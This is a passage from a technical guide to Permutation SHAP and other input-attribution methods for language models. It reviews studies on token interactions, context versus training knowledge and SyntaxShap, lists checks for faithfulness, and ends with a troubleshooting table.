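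Position had the largest influence on how strongly tokens interacted. In both models, two tokens interacted less the further apart they were and the further they were from the target. Singhvi and colleagues infer that the models treat distant context more like a bag of words, in which each word contributes independently of the others. At short distances, interactions were much stronger in GPT-2 than in BERT. So in a GPT-2 explanation, the values of the last few words before the target depend most on their neighbors.

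Singhvi and colleagues counted the grammatical links between pairs of words. An adjective, for example, is one link from its noun. Among pairs equally far apart in the text, words separated by fewer links interacted more strongly. This pattern was clearer in BERT than in GPT-2, especially for words that were far apart.

Idioms such as "break a leg" have a meaning that their separate words lack, so one would expect those words to interact more than average. In BERT they did so at all distances, but in GPT-2 only when they were further from each other and from the target. The pieces of a single word interacted less than other tokens in BERT, probably because each piece is easy to guess from the rest.

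Masking an idiom as one unit therefore makes sense, because it avoids dividing a meaning among words that don't carry it separately. But GPT-2 and BERT date from 2019 and 2018, and their results may not hold for today's much larger models.

### Context or stored knowledge

A model can take a fact from the prompt or from what it learned in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) tested whether attribution scores can be used to tell which source the model used. The tests used Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B, which are newer than Gao's models but also no longer the latest.

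They trained each model further on a collection of cybersecurity texts and kept a second collection out of the training. They then asked 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with six passages, three from each collection. This let them compare the scores for the same passages before and after a model had learned some of the content.

None of the four methods they tested samples permutations:

- ContextCite hides random sets of passages and fits a linear model to the resulting scores.
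- AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out.
- TracLLM searches for important passages and scores them in a similar way to leave-one-out.
- TokenShapley combines Shapley-style values with a search for similar examples, based on the model's internal representations.

The rankings changed considerably after the extra training. Their overlap was between 0.34 and 0.56 across the methods, on a measure that gives most weight to the top ranks and equals 1 for identical rankings. The scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which all use the log-probability of the response, also tended to fall. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly.

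Trinh and colleagues then used the scores to guess whether each passage came from the training collection or from the one the model had never seen. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The scores may contain no information about the source, or the labels may be a poor standard, since they record where a passage came from and not whether the model used it. A model can draw on a passage in the prompt even if it saw the same text in training.

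Trinh and colleagues call the shifting scores unfaithful because, in their view, a passage that supports the answer should keep its score whether or not the model already knows the content. That is reasonable for a tool that finds evidence or citations. Permutation SHAP instead measures how much the text adds for this particular model, so the value should fall when the model already knows the content, as in the example of Beyoncé's birthplace.

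A low value can mean that a passage is irrelevant or that the model didn't need it. The base value often shows which is more likely. If the answer is already probable with every passage masked, low values aren't evidence that the passages fail to support it.

Copies within the prompt cause a similar problem. On its own, the passage that ContextCite ranked highest gave Qwen3 32B 57% of the accuracy gain that the full context gave. Removing it from the full context reduced the gain by only 7%, presumably because the other passages held much of the same information.

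## Checking the values and finding where they mislead

Permutation SHAP returns a number for every unit even when the masking is poor, there are too few passes, or the program has a bug. The six checks listed here, roughly in order of effort, can expose such problems.

| Check | What it can catch | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the sum of the values with the change in the score | Incomplete orders, mixed-up targets, a wrong base value | Whether the individual values are right |
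| Repeat with a second random seed | Too few passes | Errors that both runs share |
| Repeat with a second masking option | Values that come from the placeholder | Damage that both options cause |
| Keep or remove the top-ranked units and rescore | A ranking unrelated to what the model uses | Whether any other ranking would do as well |
| Do the same with random rankings | A test that every ranking passes | Whether the values have the right size |
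| Explain a prompt with a planted cause | Mistakes anywhere in the procedure | Whether the method works as well on ordinary prompts |

### Why a correct sum proves little

If the target is fixed and the score has no random noise, the base value and the token values should add up to the full prompt's score. If they don't, the program has a mistake. For example, the base value may come from a different prompt template, or the values may be in log-odds while the score is in log-probability. The full prompt's score should come from running the original prompt outside the explainer. This catches maskers that change the tokens by splitting and rejoining the text even when nothing is hidden.

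A correct sum is little evidence that the values are good, because every complete order gives the right total. Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *Progressive Inference* with a method designed to use little compute, for text classifiers built on GPT-style models. They record the model's prediction after each token and credit the token with the change. The values add up correctly, but Kariyappa and colleagues concede that they are worse than SHAP values, because each one measures the effect of adding a token to a single coalition, the tokens before it.

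Even random numbers can pass this check if the same amount is added to each. For example, if three units together raised the score by 8, adding 2.1 to each of the random numbers 0.4, −1.0 and 2.3 gives 2.5, 1.1 and 4.4, which add up to 8.

### A second seed and a second masking option

The second seed should change only the orders of unmasking. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024), a position paper, lists 17 problems, one of which is that a new seed for text generation can produce a different next token and so a completely different explanation. The target therefore has to stay the same in both runs. If the rankings still differ, the estimate needs more passes. The standard errors usually reveal the same problem, but they can miss an interaction that no pass happened to credit to a given word.

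It helps if the second masking option has different weaknesses from the first. Deletion moves the remaining words closer together, while an ellipsis adds characters, so a result that holds under both is unlikely to come from either side effect. Switching from "..." to "___" is a weaker test because both add characters. If a word ranks second with ellipses and twentieth with deletion, a report of either rank should name the masking used.

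For a few important tokens, a more careful replacement is affordable. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid placeholders by averaging over every token that could stand in the gap:

$$A_i = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\sum_t q_i(t)\; p(y \mid x_{i \to t})}$$

Here $x_{i \to t}$ is the prompt with token $t$ in position $i$, and $q_i(t)$ is the probability of $t$ given the rest of the prompt. Bayes' rule gives this probability from the model's own predictions by combining how likely $t$ is after the earlier tokens with how likely the later tokens are after $t$. The result is a leave-one-out value that takes about one model run for every token in the vocabulary, which is far too many to repeat for each coalition in Permutation SHAP. The replacements also fit the context, so a token that is easy to guess gets a value near 0 even if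 the model depends on it.

### Keeping or removing the top-ranked units

A keep test leaves only the highest-ranked units visible and measures how much of the score remains. A removal test masks those units and measures how far the score falls. Both are common measures of faithfulness, but exact Shapley values can fail them.

The two invented prompts below have four units each. In the first, the model needs at least one of two copies of a number, and the other two units are irrelevant. In the second, having at least one of three copies is worth 1 point, and a separate detail is worth 0.3. Each test keeps or removes the top two units.

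| Prompt | Full score | Ranking by | Score with top two kept | Score with top two removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies, two irrelevant units | 1 | Shapley value | 1 | 0 |
| Two copies, two irrelevant units | 1 | Leave-one-out | 0.83 on average | 0.83 on average |
| Three copies, one detail | 1.3 | Shapley value | 1 | 1.3 |
| Three copies, one detail | 1.3 | Leave-one-out | 1.3 | 1 |

In the first prompt, leave-one-out gives every unit 0, so its ranking is arbitrary and Shapley values do better on both tests. In the second, each copy has a Shapley value of 1/3, just above the detail's 0.3, so the two top-ranked units are copies of the same number and leave-one-out does better on both tests. Since all the values in the table are exact, a poor test result can come from repetition in the prompt rather than from errors in the values.

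The number of units to keep is also a judgment call. Zhao and Shan avoid a cutoff by randomly setting individual numbers in each token's embedding to zero, with a probability that depends on the token's importance score. This tests the whole ranking at once, but the resulting input is even less like text.

Comparing the result with random rankings shows how much the SHAP ranking contributes. If removing its top five of 50 words lowers the log-probability of the target by 3.0, but removing five random words lowers it by 2.8 on average, the ranking has contributed almost nothing. With 19 random rankings, a method that is no better than chance has a 5% probability of beating all of them. A ranking that puts the last words of the prompt first is another useful baseline, since these words often matter most.

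### A prompt with a planted cause

Nobody knows the right values for an ordinary prompt in advance, but when a prompt contains a planted cause, we know at least part of the answer. Zhao and Shan use LongRA, a dataset in which each prompt contains one word of a related pair and leads the model towards the other. One prompt says that the speaker's flight landed in Japan, adds an irrelevant sentence about a dream, and ends with "I was staying in the capital". The expected next word is "Tokyo", so a sensible explanation should score "Japan" well above any word in the dream sentence. Zhao and Shan keep a prompt only if the model makes the same prediction with and without the irrelevant sentence.

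A made-up fact works even better, because the model can't have learned it in training. One could insert "The access code is 7341", ask for the code, and confirm that the answer becomes unlikely when the sentence is deleted. The sentence should then get most of the credit. Inserting it twice tests how the method handles copies. Each copy should get about half of the credit, while leave-one-out should give both a value close to 0.

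An irrelevant sentence is useful as a control. If masking does a constant amount of damage per masked unit, as in the earlier formula, the irrelevant sentence gets exactly that amount as its value. A control value of 1.5 would be a reason to distrust every other value of about 1.5.

In their position paper, Amara and colleagues point out that the designer of such a test knows which word should matter most but not what values the other words should get. They also advise choosing targets that depend on particular words. After "My grandmother is", the next token "a" hardly depends on any particular word, so almost any explanation would look acceptable.

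An explanation can also suggest an edit to test. Shilpika and colleagues gave the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct a text about the Cassini space probe, labeled "Passage", and asked when the probe was launched. The answer was garbled but contained the right year, 1997. The second half of "Passage" had a negative score, and the token the model preferred in its place was the end of "Sentence". When they changed the label to "Sentence", the model's answer began "The answer is 1997." This is a single example, but the edit tests the explanation on readable text, without masking.

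### SyntaxShap's comparison: good on GPT-2, worse than random on Mistral

In *SyntaxShap*, Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024) tested seven ways of ranking input words on GPT-2 and the base version of Mistral 7B. One of them, sampled Shapley values, averages each word's marginal contribution over random orders, so it is Permutation SHAP without the reversed orders.

The inputs were single English sentences of at most 15 tokens with the last token cut off. The Negation dataset has 534 short sentences in pairs, one with a negation and one without. Generics contains general statements, of which over 3,300 remained after filtering, and ROCStories contains sentences from everyday stories, of which over 1,500 remained. For every sentence, each method ranked the words by their influence on the model's most likely next token. Amara and colleagues kept the top 50% of the words, hid the rest with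 an attention mask, and measured the change in the model's top ten predictions:

$$\text{div@10} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \sum_{k=1}^{10} \left[ p(y_{ik} \mid x_i) - p(y_{ik} \mid \tilde x_i) \right]$$

Here $M$ is the number of sentences, $x_i$ is a full sentence, $\tilde x_i$ is the same sentence with half its words hidden, and $y_{ik}$ is the $k$-th most likely token after the full sentence. If the ten tokens have a combined probability of 0.80 after the full sentence and 0.55 after the reduced one, div@10 is 0.25. A lower value is better because it means the kept words preserve more of the prediction.

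| Method | Mistral, Negation | Mistral, Generics | Mistral, ROCStories | GPT-2, Negation | GPT-2, Generics | GPT-2, ROCStories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.574 | 0.711 | 0.657 | 0.501 | 0.572 | 0.578 |
| LIME | 0.577 | 0.689 | 0.660 | 0.555 | 0.590 | 0.591 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.594 | 0.760 | 0.705 | 0.239 | 0.257 | 0.253 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.684 | 0.786 | 0.723 | 0.251 | 0.283 | 0.284 |
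| Partition explainer | 0.599 | 0.708 | 0.667 | 0.462 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.499 | 0.638 | 0.612 | 0.273 | 0.350 | 0.357 |
| SyntaxShap-W | 0.449 | 0.674 | 0.637 | 0.259 | 0.429 | 0.414 |

On GPT-2, sampled Shapley values had roughly half the random score and ranked second, behind leave-one-out. On Mistral, they were the worst of the seven methods on every dataset. Results varied by no more than 0.007 across four random seeds, so this isn't due to chance.

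Too few samples can't explain the worse-than-random results on Mistral either. Sampling noise makes a ranking more like a random one, but it doesn't systematically make it worse than random. Leave-one-out, which involves no sampling, also had excellent results on GPT-2 and worse-than-random results on Mistral, so the cause probably affected both methods.

One possible cause is that both came from Captum, which replaces hidden tokens with a baseline, while the test hid tokens with an attention mask. Values computed with one way of hiding tokens may not predict how a model responds to another. If the baseline was Captum's default, token 0, GPT-2 received exclamation marks in place of the hidden tokens and Mistral received its unknown-word token. In Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's experiments, that kind of replacement made nearly every input unnatural for the instruction-tuned Gemma model.

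The values also explain only the most likely token, while div@10 covers ten. A word that makes the second candidate more likely and the first less likely can get a negative value and be hidden early, even though keeping it would improve the test score. But this mismatch also applies to GPT-2, so it is unlikely to be the main cause.

The test's masking may also affect the results. Hiding half of a ten-word sentence usually leaves a fragment, and a ranking that leaves a grammatical one has an advantage. Amara and colleagues repeated the test with random words in place of the hidden ones. The scores for Mistral barely changed, and the order of the methods stayed the same for both models. This makes it less likely that the attention mask alone produced the results, but random words also disrupt a sentence, so the repeated test doesn't rule out an effect from broken sentences.

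### How SyntaxShap restricts the coalitions

SyntaxShap uses a dependency tree, which usually has the main verb at the top, its subject and objects below it, and their modifiers further down. An allowed coalition contains every word down to some level of the tree, plus any selection of words from the next level. SyntaxShap adds a word only to allowed coalitions that contain nothing below that word's level, and the word's value is the unweighted average of its marginal contributions to them. SyntaxShap-W divides this value by the word's level number, which favors words near the top.

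In the first version of the Paris example, suppose the tree has "is" at the top, "capital" below it and "France" below "capital".

| Unit | Coalitions it can join | Changes in the score | SyntaxShap | SyntaxShap-W | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is" | None visible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "capital" | None visible; "is" | 1, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| "France" | None visible; "is"; "is" and "capital" | 3, 4, 7 | 4.67 | 1.56 | 5 |
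| Total | | | 5.67 | 2.06 | 8 |

The SyntaxShap values sum to less than the full change of 8 because the method's coalitions and equal weights don't correspond to an average over complete orders. In the example, the interaction between "capital" and "France" adds nothing to the value of "capital", since "capital" never joins a coalition that already contains "France". Amara and colleagues attribute the loss of additivity to language models being nonlinear and to more words not always raising the score. That can't be the reason, because ordinary Shapley values add up to the full change for any score function.

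SyntaxShap-W's extra weights depend only on grammar, not on the model, yet they improved the test results for both Mistral and GPT-2 on the Negation sentences. This suggests that the test partly rewards keeping a sentence's basic grammatical structure, although the same weights made the results worse on the other two datasets.

Amara and colleagues also looked at 22 Negation sentences where Mistral's prediction ignored the negation, as in "A father is not a father". SyntaxShap and its weighted version ranked the negation first in more than 80% of these cases. Amara and colleagues interpret this as a difference between the model's reasoning and ours. It could also mean that the explanation was wrong, or that "not" made the repeated word more likely. Deleting "not" and scoring the same target again, which takes one extra run per sentence, would help distinguish between these possibilities.

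### Gradient methods and leave-one-out

Gradient methods measure how sensitive the score is to small changes in each token's embedding. They need access to the model's weights but far fewer runs than Permutation SHAP. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh compared gradient methods with Kernel SHAP in the experiments described earlier, in which an editor model rewrites the top-ranked tokens of a movie review until Gemma-2b changes its answer. The table shows the average percentage of tokens the editor had to replace (lower is better), with the range over three editors.

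| Method | Fine-tuned, SST-2 | Fine-tuned, IMDB | Instruction-tuned, SST-2 | Instruction-tuned, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 32.2–34.8 | 29.1–32.4 | 40.3–42.0 | 42.1–44.0 |
| Erasure | 33.4–36.6 | 32.7–34.4 | 40.8–41.5 | 42.8–43.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.7–45.8 | 42.5–44.3 | 44.0–45.4 | 43.2–44.0 |
| Kernel SHAP | 44.1–45.9 | 43.3–44.2 | 43.5–44.0 | 42.9–43.9 |
| Random | 44.3–46.0 | 42.7–43.8 | 44.3–44.8 | 45.4–46.1 |

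With the fine-tuned model, gradient norm did slightly better than erasure, while integrated gradients did no better than Kernel SHAP. With the instruction-tuned model, all the differences were small, partly because the editor stopped at 50% whether or not the answer had changed. This limits how far apart the averages can be.

Kernel SHAP may have done badly because of a scaling step unrelated to Shapley values. The test is meant to explain why the model preferred one answer to another, so the right value for each token is its value for the chosen answer minus its value for the alternative. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh divided each set of values by its length (the square root of the sum of squares) before subtracting. Suppose two tokens have values of 4 and 3 for the chosen answer and 0.3 and −0.4 for the alternative. The correct differences are 3.7 and 3.4, so the first token ranks higher. Scaling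 turns the values into 0.8 and 0.6 for the chosen answer and 0.6 and −0.8 for the alternative. The differences are then 0.2 and 1.4, so the second token ranks higher. Integrated gradients, whose values were scaled the same way, also came close to random on the fine-tuned model.

### ContextCite and other tests on newer models

ContextCite, which dates from 2024, uses a linear surrogate. For each random set of visible passages $S$, it approximates the log-probability of the response by

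$$\hat v(S) = b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i$$

The weight $w_i$ is the score of passage $i$. Kernel SHAP also fits a linear model, but with the Shapley weights and a fixed total. If every coalition is equally likely and the sample is large enough, an unweighted fit gives the Banzhaf value instead of the Shapley value. ContextCite also tends to set many weights to exactly 0, which makes the result easier to read. But with ten copies of the invoice total, each copy's Banzhaf value is only 1/512, so such a fit could easily drop all ten.

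Trinh and colleagues compared ContextCite with three other methods on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. Their results for Qwen3 8B show how much the winner depends on the measure:

| Method | Fall in log-probability when the top unit is removed | Accuracy of predicted effects (LDS) | Accuracy-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 61.66 | **0.96** | 0.33 |
| AttriBoT | **99.75** | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| TracLLM | 50.23 | 0.76 | **0.62** |
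| TokenShapley | 49.81 | 0.56 | 0.30 |

Higher is better in every column. The first two columns use TyDiQA, a dataset of questions in many languages. LDS measures how well a method's scores predict which randomly hidden sets of units lower the log-probability most. The last column uses the cybersecurity questions and measures benefit by correct answers instead of log-probabilities. Its score is the square root of the share of the context's benefit that the top passage provides on its own times the share that is lost when only that passage is removed, so a passage has to do well on both.

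The first measure is essentially leave-one-out, which AttriBoT approximates. LDS tests how well a method predicts the same kind of effects that ContextCite fits. Trinh and colleagues point out that such tests favor methods that resemble them. TracLLM came third on both measures but did best on the test of whether the model still answered correctly.

*TokenShapley* (2025) describes a method that computes exact Shapley values for a nearest-neighbor model, which predicts a token by looking up similar prefixes. These values describe the nearest-neighbor model rather than how the language model responds to masking, so TokenShapley's low scores are not evidence against Permutation SHAP.

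### Shared credit and hidden interactions

A common objection is that Shapley values make repeated information look unimportant. If ten copies of an invoice total in a prompt share a value of 1, each copy gets 0.1 and ranks below an unrelated phrase with a value of 0.15.

The equal split is correct because no copy matters more than another, but it is a mistake to read the ranking one unit at a time. Masking all ten copies as a single unit gives that unit the full point. Copies can be harder to find when they are worded differently, but a passage that is enough on its own to produce the answer, yet can be removed with little harm, probably has one. Trinh and colleagues explain that if removing a passage does great harm but the passage isn't enough on its own, the answer also needs something from elsewhere.

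Averaging can also hide interactions completely. Suppose two words each raise the score by 1 when visible alone, but cancel each other when both are visible. Each word adds 1 when revealed first and subtracts 1 when revealed second, so both Shapley values are 0. The two words look irrelevant, although deleting either one raises the score by 1.

The averages don't show how units interact, but one can calculate the interaction from the model runs. With only two units, one paired pass covers all four coalitions, and the interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. In a long prompt, one can calculate it for a few suspicious pairs and report each unit's effect when added alone and when added last, as Mohammadi does in the flight experiment.

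### Do the axioms serve the user's purpose?

The axioms define how to divide a total fairly, but a user may want something else. Kumar and colleagues argued in 2020 that Shapley values don't suit the goals people usually have when they ask for an explanation. In 2021, Fryer and colleagues made a narrower argument about feature selection, where the aim is to find a small set of inputs that works well. According to Amara and colleagues, Fryer's group found that the axioms don't guarantee values suited to this task and can even work against it.

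In the prompt with three copies and a separate detail, the symmetry axiom gives all three copies the same value, so keeping the two parts with the highest values keeps two copies and drops the detail. Someone who wants to shorten a prompt should therefore compare shortened prompts directly and use Shapley values at most to decide which ones to try first.

Amara and colleagues cite the work on feature selection to defend SyntaxShap's loss of additivity. But evidence that an axiom doesn't help with feature selection isn't evidence that values explain a prediction better without it. A user who wants to know how much each sentence contributed to a change in log-probability still needs values that add up to that change.

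### What the impossibility results rule out

The best-known impossibility result, published by Bilodeau and colleagues in 2024, covers methods, including SHAP, whose values add up to the change in the score and are linear in the score. For sufficiently flexible models, such as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing on some questions about the model's behavior, such as how the output responds when a feature changes slightly.

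Three units form eight coalitions, each with its own score, but an explanation keeps only the base value and three Shapley values. Some information must be lost, so three interchangeable copies can have the same values as three indispensable facts.

This rules out using the values alone to predict what an edit will do, but one can still make the edit and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing it with repeated model runs. SHAP can still work for some models. If the units don't interact under the chosen masking, each value equals the effect of masking that unit.

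### Influence of the input and computation inside the model

Permutation SHAP uses only inputs and scores, so it can't distinguish programs that produce the same scores in different ways. For example, a program that adds two numbers and one that looks up the answer in a table have the same Shapley values if their scores match for every coalition.

The objection is correct, and it applies to any method that treats the model as a black box. Shilpika and colleagues accept this. They deliberately ignore the model's internal structure and make no claim about its decision process. Finding the mechanism requires other methods, such as changing the model's internal activations and observing the effect. Black-box results can still rule out some accounts of the mechanism. For example, if masking the access code in a prompt in several different ways doesn't change the answer's score, the model doesn't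 need to copy the code from that place.

### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely causes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The values don't add up to the change in the score | Incomplete orders, different targets or templates, random scores | Score the full and fully masked prompts separately; use teacher forcing or store the scores |
| Two seeds give different rankings | Too few passes, interactions among three or more units | Run more passes or use larger units |
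| The explanation changes although the prompt is the same | The model generated a new target | Fix the target before computing the values |
| The ranking changes with the masking | The model reacts to placeholders or broken grammar | Use larger units; report only what holds under both options |
| Nearly all values are positive and about the same size | Each masked unit does similar damage | Add an irrelevant sentence as a control, or explain the difference between two candidate words |
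| The last word before the target gets most of the credit | Masking it leaves the prompt ending in a placeholder | Keep the last word visible, or explain the difference between two candidate words |
| One piece of a word gets most of the credit | The remaining pieces are easy to guess | Mask the whole word as one unit |
| Passages that state the answer get low values | Copies elsewhere in the prompt, or knowledge from training | Mask all the copies together; check whether the base value is already high |
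| A value is near 0, but deleting the unit changes the answer | Effects that cancel in different coalitions | Report the unit's effects when added alone and when added last |
| A value is large, but deleting the unit changes nothing | Another unit supplies the same information | Delete both units together |
| Removing the top units does no more harm than removing random ones | Repeated information, a poor ranking, or damage from the test's own masking | Group the copies, try another masking option, then test a prompt with a planted cause |
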